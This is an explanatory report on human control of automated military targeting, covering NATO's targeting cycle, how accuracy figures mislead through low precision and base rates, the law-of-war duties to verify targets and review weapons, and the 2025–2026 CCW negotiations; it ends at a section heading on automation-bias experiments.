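# Human control of automated targeting and independent checks on its claimed accuracy

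## How automated targeting works and what control and verification mean

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify and rank the people, vehicles and buildings that an armed force may attack, and in some weapons to carry out the attack. Simple forms are decades old. Ships have long carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and planners have long used programs to estimate how much damage a bomb will do around its target. More recently, armed forces have used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, for the earlier and larger task of finding targets.

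In most of these systems a person still approves the attack. That person may see only a box drawn on a video image, or a name on a list with a score beside it, and may have no separate way to check whether the machine is right. Any figure for how often it is right usually comes from the company that built the system or the force that uses it. The debate over human control of targeting is about whether approval under these conditions amounts to control. A related debate is about who could check the accuracy figure, and with what powers.

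### From sensor to strike

Firing a weapon is a small part of targeting. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's procedure as a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with a damage assessment. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, sat in on targeting courses and war games and talked with more than fifty practitioners, so her account goes somewhat beyond the published doctrine. A hypothetical target, a truck-mounted missile launcher parked in a factory yard, can illustrate the cycle.

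NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, which might include ballistic missiles, so a launcher can be a possible target before anyone has seen it. The commander of the joint force turns the council's aims into tasks, and analysts then look for specific targets in drone video, satellite images and pictures that local people post online. There is more of this material than people can view. By Ekelhof's figures, one person would need twenty-four years to watch the drone footage from 2008 alone, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what came in. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as an attempt to automate watching drone video and labelling what it shows. Another American project aimed to teach a program what is normal for mobile launchers, so that it could alert an analyst when one moved into a threatening posture. A third program was meant to work out where a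 photograph had been taken.

All this yields a detection, which means that something of interest is at this spot. Identification establishes that it is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy and that it still works as a launcher. Staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct, and validate it by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war without risking too much harm to civilians. Information can become outdated at this stage. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents use a hospital as a command post, but a week later they may have moved on and local people may have started to come back.

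If the launcher passes, one of the services nominates it for a joint target list. A board of legal, political and military advisers puts it before the commander, who can approve it, reject it or suspend it until better intelligence arrives. Planners use programs to match a weapon to the launcher and to estimate the damage to its surroundings. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the attack to, for example, an air unit. Its crews find the launcher again, fix its position, track it, aim, fire and assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and some run at the same time.

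Public debate concentrates on the firing of weapons. Before a weapon is fired, a program may have selected the footage an analyst watched, labelled an object in it a "launcher", placed that object on the map and estimated who would die nearby. Ekelhof reports one estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. She argues that technology that determines what people see can influence an attack as much as technology that releases a weapon, perhaps more.

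### Weapons that select, software that proposes

The Pentagon defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon only pursues a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has already selected. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person who decides whether to attack.

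In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics lump very different systems together and apply the faults of one to all of them. They trace decision support back to the 1970s. Early versions used hand-built decision trees. MetaConstellation, a current system from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and marks objects in them. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues add that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. They also criticize Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine and claims to hold two billion images from Russian social media. It remains unclear how reliable Clearview's system is.

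Which category a weapon falls into depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. The manufacturer said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, but a change of policy would make the same drone an autonomous weapon. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks or only selected a description that the drones applied.

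With decision support, a person must approve an attack after the system detects a target. This approval step can fix the problems with autonomous weapons only if the person can check the proposed target independently. An operator who approves every proposal delays the attacks and signs off on them but prevents none.

### Two phrases for the human role

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. Supporters generally use the phrase to mean that people, and not only machines, decide on the use of force, with enough understanding, time and power to stop it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where a person presses a button only because a light has come on.

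The American phrase is slightly older. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to send the weapon, without having any control over it afterwards. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the appropriate level of judgment differs between environments. The campaigners' phrase is not much more precise. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that it could mean starting the launch from 4,000 miles away, or watching the weapon until impact with a chance to abort. She doubts that either should be called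 "meaningful".

Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the resulting work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing law of war already provides a framework. The experts adopted a report on 4 September, and EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing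 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner and a rule that a human review targets selected by AI before an attack. These deletions bear directly on accuracy claims. A reliability requirement would have given outsiders something specific to ask about.

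In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", and the final text uses "elaborate" instead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has kept to the older vocabulary throughout, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the conference, called on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

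### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a town has 100,000 inhabitants and 2,000 of them are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system is right about the 1,800 fighters it flags and the 93,100 other people it leaves alone, which is 94,900 out of 100,000. Its overall accuracy is therefore 94.9 per cent, lower than the 98 per cent that a system would score by flagging nobody.

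The 4,900 wrong flags are false positives, meaning people (or objects, in other systems) that the system wrongly marks as targets. Precision is the share of marked targets that really are targets, here 1,800 out of 6,700, or about 27 per cent. Nearly three flags in four are therefore wrong. An official could truthfully describe this system as finding 90 per cent of fighters, as 94.9 per cent accurate, or as wrongly flagging only 5 per cent of civilians. None of these figures gives the likelihood that a person on the list belongs there, which is what matters to that person.

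Precision also depends on the place. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the system flags and *f* the share of others that it flags, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If an army uses the same system, with its software unchanged, in a town with 200 fighters among 100,000 people, it flags 180 of the fighters and 4,990 other people. Precision falls to about 3.5 per cent, while overall accuracy rises slightly to 95.0 per cent. This is a favourable case, because it assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same in the new town, where people may dress, travel and use their phones differently.

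Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. Calibration is how closely that score matches how often the system is right. If the screen showed "90 per cent" beside each of the 6,700 flags and the system were well calibrated, about 6,030 of those flagged would be fighters, but only 1,800 are.

Every number so far depends on ground truth, the independently established facts against which someone scores the output. The example stipulates who the fighters are, but in a war someone has to find out, and people may disagree about who counts as a fighter. If the analysts scoring the output have already seen the machine's flags, or rely on the same phone records, a high score mostly shows that two readings of the same data agree. Strikes do not establish these facts either, since, as Ekelhof notes, harm to civilians may not be visible after an air attack until someone makes an assessment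 on the ground.

### The argument that approval is not control

The case against treating an operator's approval as control has three premises.

1. A person controls an attack only if that person can tell whether the detection behind it is right.
2. Telling this takes either evidence independent of the system, or well-founded knowledge of the system's error rate in the present conditions.
3. Operators often have neither.

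It follows that operators who approve attacks often do not control them, even when they hold the power to refuse.

Human control of an automated attack depends on both the power to stop it and enough information to tell when to stop it. One can object that the power to refuse is control by itself and that information is a separate good, but a person who has no idea when to stop an attack can do little more than guess. Being able to tell should not mean being certain. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a standard of control that demanded more than this would rule out most of what soldiers have done.

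The two kinds of knowledge in the next premise are not equally useful. An error rate describes flags in general. An operator in the imaginary town who knows that precision is 27 per cent has good reason to distrust the whole list but cannot tell which people on it are the 1,800 fighters. Independent evidence bears on the particular person. Suppose it lets the operator throw out 80 per cent of the wrong flags but also leads to the rejection of 10 per cent of the right ones. Then 1,620 fighters and 980 other people remain. Precision rises to about 62 per cent, which is a large gain, but more than a third of the approved targets are still mistakes. If the system were wrong once in ten thousand flags, knowing the rate would be nearly as good as checking, so it matters a great deal whether the published figure is true.

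A second look at the same video, from the same angle and with the machine's label already on it, shares most of the machine's sources of error, so it is not an independent check. Separate evidence does not guarantee a right answer either. Cummings recounts how American fighter pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One accident investigation counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown.

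The claim that operators often lack both kinds of knowledge is empirical, and it will be truer of some systems than others. A soldier who can see the tank has his own evidence, but an analyst reviewing a queue of flagged targets from another continent probably doesn't. The analyst may rely on the machine anyway, since people tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. A test last year on a range at home could not include the present conditions, so the error rate it measured may not apply to them.

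### Control before the attack

The main reply, based on Ekelhof's view, is that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, not only at its end: in setting objectives, in vetting and validating targets, and in the commander's decision on the list. The operator at the end of the chain was never supposed to re-establish the facts. A pilot who bombs a building on a list does not re-establish them either, and few people conclude that nobody controlled the bombing.

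Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". Her article in Technology and Society separates two decisions. In one, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the other, made during the weapon's design, somebody has to show that the weapon can recognise and engage that target with better odds than a human. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets and does better against them than a pilot under stress. She holds that if weapons could one day do the same with moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them.

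Real-time supervision by a tired person with four seconds to decide is a poor safeguard, and a careful decision made weeks ahead may be far better. But the planner who puts the launcher on the list also works from labels and locations that a program supplied, so the planner also needs either separate evidence or a trustworthy error rate. When planning fails, everyone at later stages works from the mistake. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a flawed review had led planners to mistake the embassy's position for that of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings, who also describes this case, says the line of accountability was at least clear, though only after the bombing.

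She concedes that certifying the weapon itself is also difficult. She wrote in 2019 that nobody had found a way to show that an autonomous system outperforms people at a complex, safety-critical task, and that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision program would misidentify something, such as a school bus lying on its side. Image recognition has improved since then, which lowers the error rate in tested conditions, but the rate in untested conditions remains unknown.

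A certificate is a claim about accuracy. Cummings's scheme puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers and the military services that buy from them, under international standards that did not yet exist. These parties also have the strongest interest in passing certification. If control is to rest on their certificate instead of on what the operator can see, someone independent of them must be able to question it.

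### Tests, audits and challenges

One way to question a claimed accuracy figure is to test the system's performance. Testers could draw 400 of the 6,700 flags at random, establish the facts about each, and estimate the precision (the share of flagged people who are fighters) to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. Almost all the effort would go into establishing the facts. To find out how many fighters the system misses, they would also have to sample the 93,300 people it did not flag, which is much more work because so few of them are fighters.

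An audit examines how somebody reached a claim, and the auditors might never run the system themselves. Auditors of the 94.9 per cent accuracy figure would want to know who drew the sample and who labelled it, whether the developer adjusted the system after seeing the results, and why the brochure gives accuracy when precision is so much lower. A claim can mislead even if the test behind it had no flaws, for example when a company uses last year's result to describe how the system performs in a war this year.

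A challenge is a procedure that lets an outsider demand an answer to a doubt. For example, a lawyer, a member of parliament or a relative of someone killed might ask what the system's precision was in a particular town and month. An official must then reply by a set date to a body that can reject the reply. Without this duty, the armed force can ignore any doubts that outsiders publish.

A bill in the US Senate shows how much these differ. In June 2026 the Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The first provision covers testing, while an auditor would need the records and the repository. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves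 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes no provision in the draft that lets anyone outside the government ask a question and get an answer.

The same article mentions that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the testing office's money by two-thirds. Whoever sets a checker's budget can reduce the checking without disputing a result, so an independent checker needs funding that the system's developer and user cannot withdraw. It also needs access to the system as the force uses it, and to the raw outputs and records. The checker must also be able to pick the cases, because even four hundred flags chosen by the developer are little evidence of the system's accuracy.

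Armed forces have a real reason to resist giving a checker the right to publish, because a list of the conditions in which a system fails also shows an enemy how to fool it. That is a reason to withhold the list, but a precision figure, with the sample size and date, would help an enemy far less. A checker who may inspect everything but publish nothing can correct the army's own estimate, but a court or a family in the town will still have only the 94.9 per cent figure.

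## What the law of war requires: verifying targets and reviewing weapons

The law of war already imposes two duties for which an accuracy figure matters. People who plan an attack must verify the target, and a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether it could use the weapon lawfully. Both duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it. The verification duty is also customary law, so it binds even states that have not joined the treaty, although states disagree about its details.

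### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and that no other rule of the treaty forbids attacking them. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. For example, a tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel qualifies by its use for as long as troops are sleeping in it.

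"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may consider the risk to the troops who would have to go and look, and the other demands on a small number of drones. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) traces the word to the negotiations of the 1970s, when one draft would have obliged planners to "ensure" that their targets were military. Britain objected that nobody could meet such an absolute obligation. The duty that resulted is one of conduct. A commander breaches it by skipping a practicable check, even if the target turns out to be a tank, but not by hitting a civilian bus after doing everything practicable.

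Switzerland and Austria argued at the time that only senior commanders could owe such a duty. The view that prevailed is close to the British military manual's, which applies the duty even to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion over the attack. By that test, an operator who can accept or reject a machine's proposal also owes the duty. An army cannot consistently claim that the operator is the human in control and that he is too junior to have to verify targets.

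States differ over how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful, as the positions Sari collects show. The British manual gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain call for reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes "mere speculation". Under an older Red Cross commentary, planners should seek more information even when doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject this as unrealistic.

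Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a number, and that number is low. In the imaginary town of the previous section, where 27 per cent of the people on the machine's list were fighters, the machine's flag alone would not meet the standard. Once an operator had used independent evidence to raise precision to 62 per cent, the list would meet it, even though more than a third of the approved targets would still be mistaken. Sari thinks any fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do. On that view, 62 per cent might be enough to fire at a launcher about to shell a city, but far too little to bomb a man in his home.

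The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that an attacker cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed to excuse a missing precaution if the precaution would have been feasible with another weapon or method. The paper does not deal with decision-support software, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an army that says its software produced targets too fast for staff to check each one, since the army chose that pace.

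### Who performs the four parts of verification

Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four parts. The first two are gathering information about a possible target and assessing how reliable that information is. The third, legal characterization, is the judgement that the target meets the definition of a military objective. The last, individuation, is establishing that the object about to be hit is the one examined in the earlier steps.

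For the launcher in the factory yard, the information might be drone images and intercepted calls. Analysts assess its reliability by checking how old the images are and whether the sources are independent of one another. A legal adviser confirms that a missile launcher of this kind is a military objective. The pilot then has to establish that the vehicle in the yard is still the launcher and not a delivery lorry that has taken its place. NATO's procedure divides these tasks among many people, sometimes over several weeks. In Sari's reading, no stage before the pilot's check fulfils the duty to verify the target. Even that check can fall short because, as Ekelhof has pointed out, a crew can satisfy the procedure for "positive identification" with a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

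When a weapon selects its own target, it takes over some of these tasks. Sari works through two configurations. The first is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars by flying into them. Before launch, its users mark out an area and load a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. The drone circles the area, compares any signal it picks up with the library, and dives at the source of a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off the attack.

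The second configuration is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. In normal use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns one target to each bomb. The manufacturer, Rafael, lets users decide under their own rules whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, and has mentioned a possible upgrade that would select the second target automatically. Sari imagines a similar system with a wider task. It would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, rank the ones it finds, divide the attack among them and track each until impact.

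| Part of verification | Radar-hunting drone | Camera-guided weapon with a wider task |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Staff compile the signal library; the drone listens for signals | Staff compile the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | Staff set how close a match must be; the drone compares | Staff set the level; the weapon scores each object against learned features |
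| Legal characterization | Staff, before launch | Staff, before launch, unless the weapon adjusts its own profiles |
| Individuation | The drone, at the moment it finds a match | The weapon, which must also keep track of the object until it strikes |

The machine's share of the decision is much larger in the second column, although the two columns look alike. A hostile radar's signal is very nearly what makes it a target, so the drone's match follows closely from the decision people made beforehand. The drone also attacks at once, so it has no time to lose the target and pick up something else. A camera has to rely on proxies such as tracks, a turret and a long barrel. Together these suggest a self-propelled gun, but how strongly depends on what else in the area looks similar. If the weapon also changes its target profiles as it learns, it begins to alter the legal decision it was supposed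 to apply.

Accuracy claims matter for the second row. The treaty requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and it sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes. Sari argues that a machine can apply this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only if the confidence score is calibrated for the place where the weapon is operating. Suppose staff set the level at 95 per cent, but matches with that score are right only half the time in the valley where the weapon is used. The weapon would then attack despite serious doubt, while the staff believed they had provided for it.

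Neither configuration accounts for civilians or civilian property near the target. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and nobody can weigh the two without knowing where the target is. A drone that homes on a radar signal has no information about a block of flats next to the radar. Sari identifies three options. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. It can assess proportionality itself, but lawyers agree that current systems cannot do this well. Or its makers can program it to abort whenever it detects civilians or civilian property nearby, which would prevent many lawful attacks.

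### When verification has to be complete

The ICRC holds that people must finish the legal assessment before they activate an autonomous weapon. It reasons that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and that an autonomous weapon by definition selects and strikes targets without them. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as starting at activation, much as the rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes the user can reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that nobody could do this without strict limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration.

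Sari replies that the duty is to verify particular objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher. When the weapon is activated, it hasn't yet detected an object, so part of the duty can't be carried out until it does. If no person is involved by then, the machine must complete the verification. Anyone who holds that only people may make legal assessments would therefore have to conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars do, but the ICRC doesn't. Sari would rather give up that premise, because Article 57 places the duty on people without specifying what instruments they use to fulfil it. He adds that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, they must do so, other things being equal.

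Part of this reply is weak because a person can verify an object without knowing which object it will be. If a commander has established that every vehicle on a closed stretch of desert is an enemy launcher, this holds for whichever one the weapon finds, and the ICRC asks for this general kind of knowledge. But such knowledge goes out of date. The ICRC also holds that information must be current up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves, and that users should be able to monitor a weapon and switch it off. Both sides therefore expect some checking after activation, but they disagree about whether a machine may do it alone.

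An example shows what each position requires. At noon, a commander launches a weapon to search twenty square kilometres of countryside for an hour. The weapon's target profile is a long truck chassis with a tilted frame on the back. At 12.40, it detects a lorry carrying pipes.

The ICRC judges the attack mainly by what the commander knew at noon. If civilian lorries that might match the profile were likely to be on those roads, launching the weapon was an indiscriminate attack, whether or not it hit one. It was also indiscriminate if the commander had no idea what else could trigger the weapon. If the army had closed off the area and the lorry got in by a route nobody could have foreseen, the commander may have done nothing unlawful.

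On Sari's account, the noon decision settled only that launchers are lawful targets, and the duty to verify applies to this lorry at 12.40. If the commander has a video link and ten seconds to look, a human check is feasible and the law requires it. If the enemy has jammed the link, or a real launcher would escape during the delay, the weapon may complete the verification alone, provided it can distinguish lorries from launchers well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

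Suppose the area contains 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, and the weapon matches 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of lorries to its profile. It would match 9 launchers and 10 lorries, a precision of 47 per cent, which is too low even for the Norwegian standard. One remedy is to use the weapon only where there are few lorries. With only 10 lorries in the area, the same software would reach a precision of almost 99 per cent. The ICRC's proposed limits work in this way. The other remedy is better recognition, on which Sari's permission depends. With 1,000 lorries in the area, a precision of 95 per cent requires a weapon that mistakes no more than about one lorry in 2,100 for a launcher. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to present the weapon with about 6,300 different lorries, typical of the area, and get no false matches.

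A commander can estimate the number of lorries from the army's own reconnaissance, but the false-match rate has to come from whoever tested the weapon. Sari probably has the better reading of the article's words, since they refer to the objectives "to be attacked". But his reading gives more weight to the false-match rate, which the commander cannot check. That is a good practical reason to keep limits like the ICRC's until somebody independent can check the rate.

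### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the same treaty is the closest thing in existing law to the certificate that Cummings proposed. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

States review their own weapons, through a commission in Belgium and through defence ministries or the armed services elsewhere. The US Army and Air Force have issued review regulations although the United States is outside the treaty. Domestic law separately governs US operational testing. Sari cites published review rules from seven countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The number of states that carry out reviews may differ, and outsiders can be sure of reviews in very few states, because a government can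 review weapons without publishing its rules or publish rules that it seldom applies.

A proper review of an autonomous weapon would need most of the information an outside auditor would want. The ICRC's list of questions includes whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensors detect what the profile describes, how reliable the software is, and how accurately the weapon hits the targets it selects. If nobody can understand or predict the output, using the weapon amounts to "blind firing" and the reviewer should reject it. The state must review the weapon again after any change that affects how it selects or attacks targets. Machine-learning software could need a new review after many of its updates, because retraining a model to recognise a new launcher may also change how often it mistakes a lorry for one.

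Article 36 requires states to make a determination but not to publish it. Governments have reason to withhold parts of a review that could show an enemy where a weapon fails or reveal technical details that belong to the manufacturer. In practice, they can use the same reasons to withhold the review's existence, date and conclusion.

It is doubtful whether decision-support software needs a review. Sari defines a weapon as an instrument of violence whose makers design or intend it to kill, injure or cause damage. A weapon system also includes the parts the weapon directly needs to work, such as launchers, sensors and control equipment. By this definition, software that gives an analyst a list of targets is not a weapon, because it produces no physical effect and at least one human decision separates it from the explosion. The ICRC excludes such software from its paper on autonomous weapons.

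The argument for reviewing a targeting program is that the article also covers a "means or method of warfare". If an army finds most of its targets with a particular program, the program is arguably part of its method of fighting. National rules differ even on hardware. Swiss rules extend reviews to platforms that can deploy weapons, while the US Navy's handbook excludes launch platforms from its definition of a weapon.

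Oddly, the narrow reading would require a review of an image-recognition program installed in a drone that attacks by itself, but might not require one when the same program marks vehicles on a screen for an officer who approves nearly all of them. The officer would still have to verify targets under Article 57, but no lawyer would have had to ask beforehand whether an officer using the program could do so.

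### The Geneva draft

The expert group in Geneva spent 2024 to 2026 on a text that might have made these duties more specific. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft, and the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far the states had come. (The initials stand for Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

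Where campaigners speak of "meaningful human control", the December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by, for example, limiting the area and duration of an operation, keeping the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and making sure that someone can deactivate it in time. Several delegations complained that that phrase was vague and that existing law contained no such rule. Sari calls the idea important but "an empty shell" until states settle which tasks a machine may perform. One clause requires the "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that only people may make the assessment, as the ICRC believes, or that a person must answer for it however it is made, so the draft leaves the dispute about timing unresolved.

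Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use, so that people understand its capabilities and limitations. They should also take measures against automation bias. The draft lists these steps and legal review among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". This is a strange place for weapon reviews, which parties to Additional Protocol I are already obliged to conduct. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the "in addition" wording so that the section could become law.

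The December draft did not require weapons to be reliable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants at an online consultation in January objected that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. By 5 June, a new draft had restored the reliability requirement, providing that the functions with which a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets should be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The draft report of July still included this requirement, along with testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) named both among the elements that states had to keep.

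The text changed again in the last week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted its report. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Yu, American and Russian diplomats got the reliability requirement removed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate spoke of "important paragraphs deleted" and said that a few delegations, which he or she did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

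The chair said at the same meeting that the final report does require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring reliability, because an army could understand the effects of a weapon that it knows often confuses lorries with launchers. A tester can measure reliability and report that a weapon has failed, but it is much harder to show that a commander did not understand a weapon's effects.

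The group did settle how its definition of autonomous weapons treats groups of targets. The June draft excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the "specific target or group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that those people must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system picks individual objects does not count. A drone swarm that a brigade sends after a known formation of tanks is therefore outside the definition, but a swarm that will accept any tank in the area as a target is within it.

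### What states would accept in November

The Review Conference in November left the instrument's legal form open because states disagreed about whether new law is needed. The United States again argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers these weapons. It had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

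Turkey set out its conditions when the expert group closed on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that each state would review weapons only under its existing obligations. It did not accept that the text reflected settled customary law, and said the report should not be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

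Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so this majority could not open negotiations. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

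The ICRC wants such rules to go further than the September text. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because a sensor can hardly distinguish a surrendering soldier from one raising a rifle. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This second rule would greatly reduce the danger to lorries, but it would not give anyone outside the army a way to know how often a weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

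### Whether an outsider can contest a review

None of these texts gives an outsider the right to contest a weapon review or a test result. Article 36 leaves the determination to the state and provides no appeal. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". In such an exchange between governments, one might learn which office conducts the other's reviews and what questions that office asks, but the other need not disclose the result for any particular weapon.

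The same draft requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. An army might investigate itself after hitting a family's lorry, but the draft gives the family no right to demand the test data or receive an answer. Neither of the two provisions the ICRC proposed in August would change this. Some arms-control treaties let one state demand an inspection of another, but the Geneva draft does not.

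Courts can sometimes examine, after an attack, what evidence the attacker had. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges found no credible intelligence to support this. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that before attacking a civilian taking part in hostilities, the army needs thoroughly verified information about that person's identity and activities. Sari cites both cases to show that verification concerns particular targets.

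If the evidence was a machine's match, judges would need to know how often such matches are wrong in conditions like those of the attack, and what error rate the commander had reason to expect. They would naturally look in the review and the tests behind it. Neither Article 36 nor the December draft obliges the state to hand these over, so a court's access to them would depend on its powers and the state's cooperation.

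## Experiments on people checking machine target identifications

The person who verifies a target often starts from a machine's suggestion, which can affect their judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and it can also lead people to stop looking for other evidence. An operator who approves a strike on a lorry because the screen labels it a launcher makes what psychologists call an error of commission. An operator who overlooks a family beside a real launcher because the software put no box around them makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

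Researchers have measured both tendencies in targeting tasks, sometimes with soldiers or officer cadets. Interpreting their results requires knowing roughly how good a reviewer must be for the review to be worthwhile.

### What a human check adds

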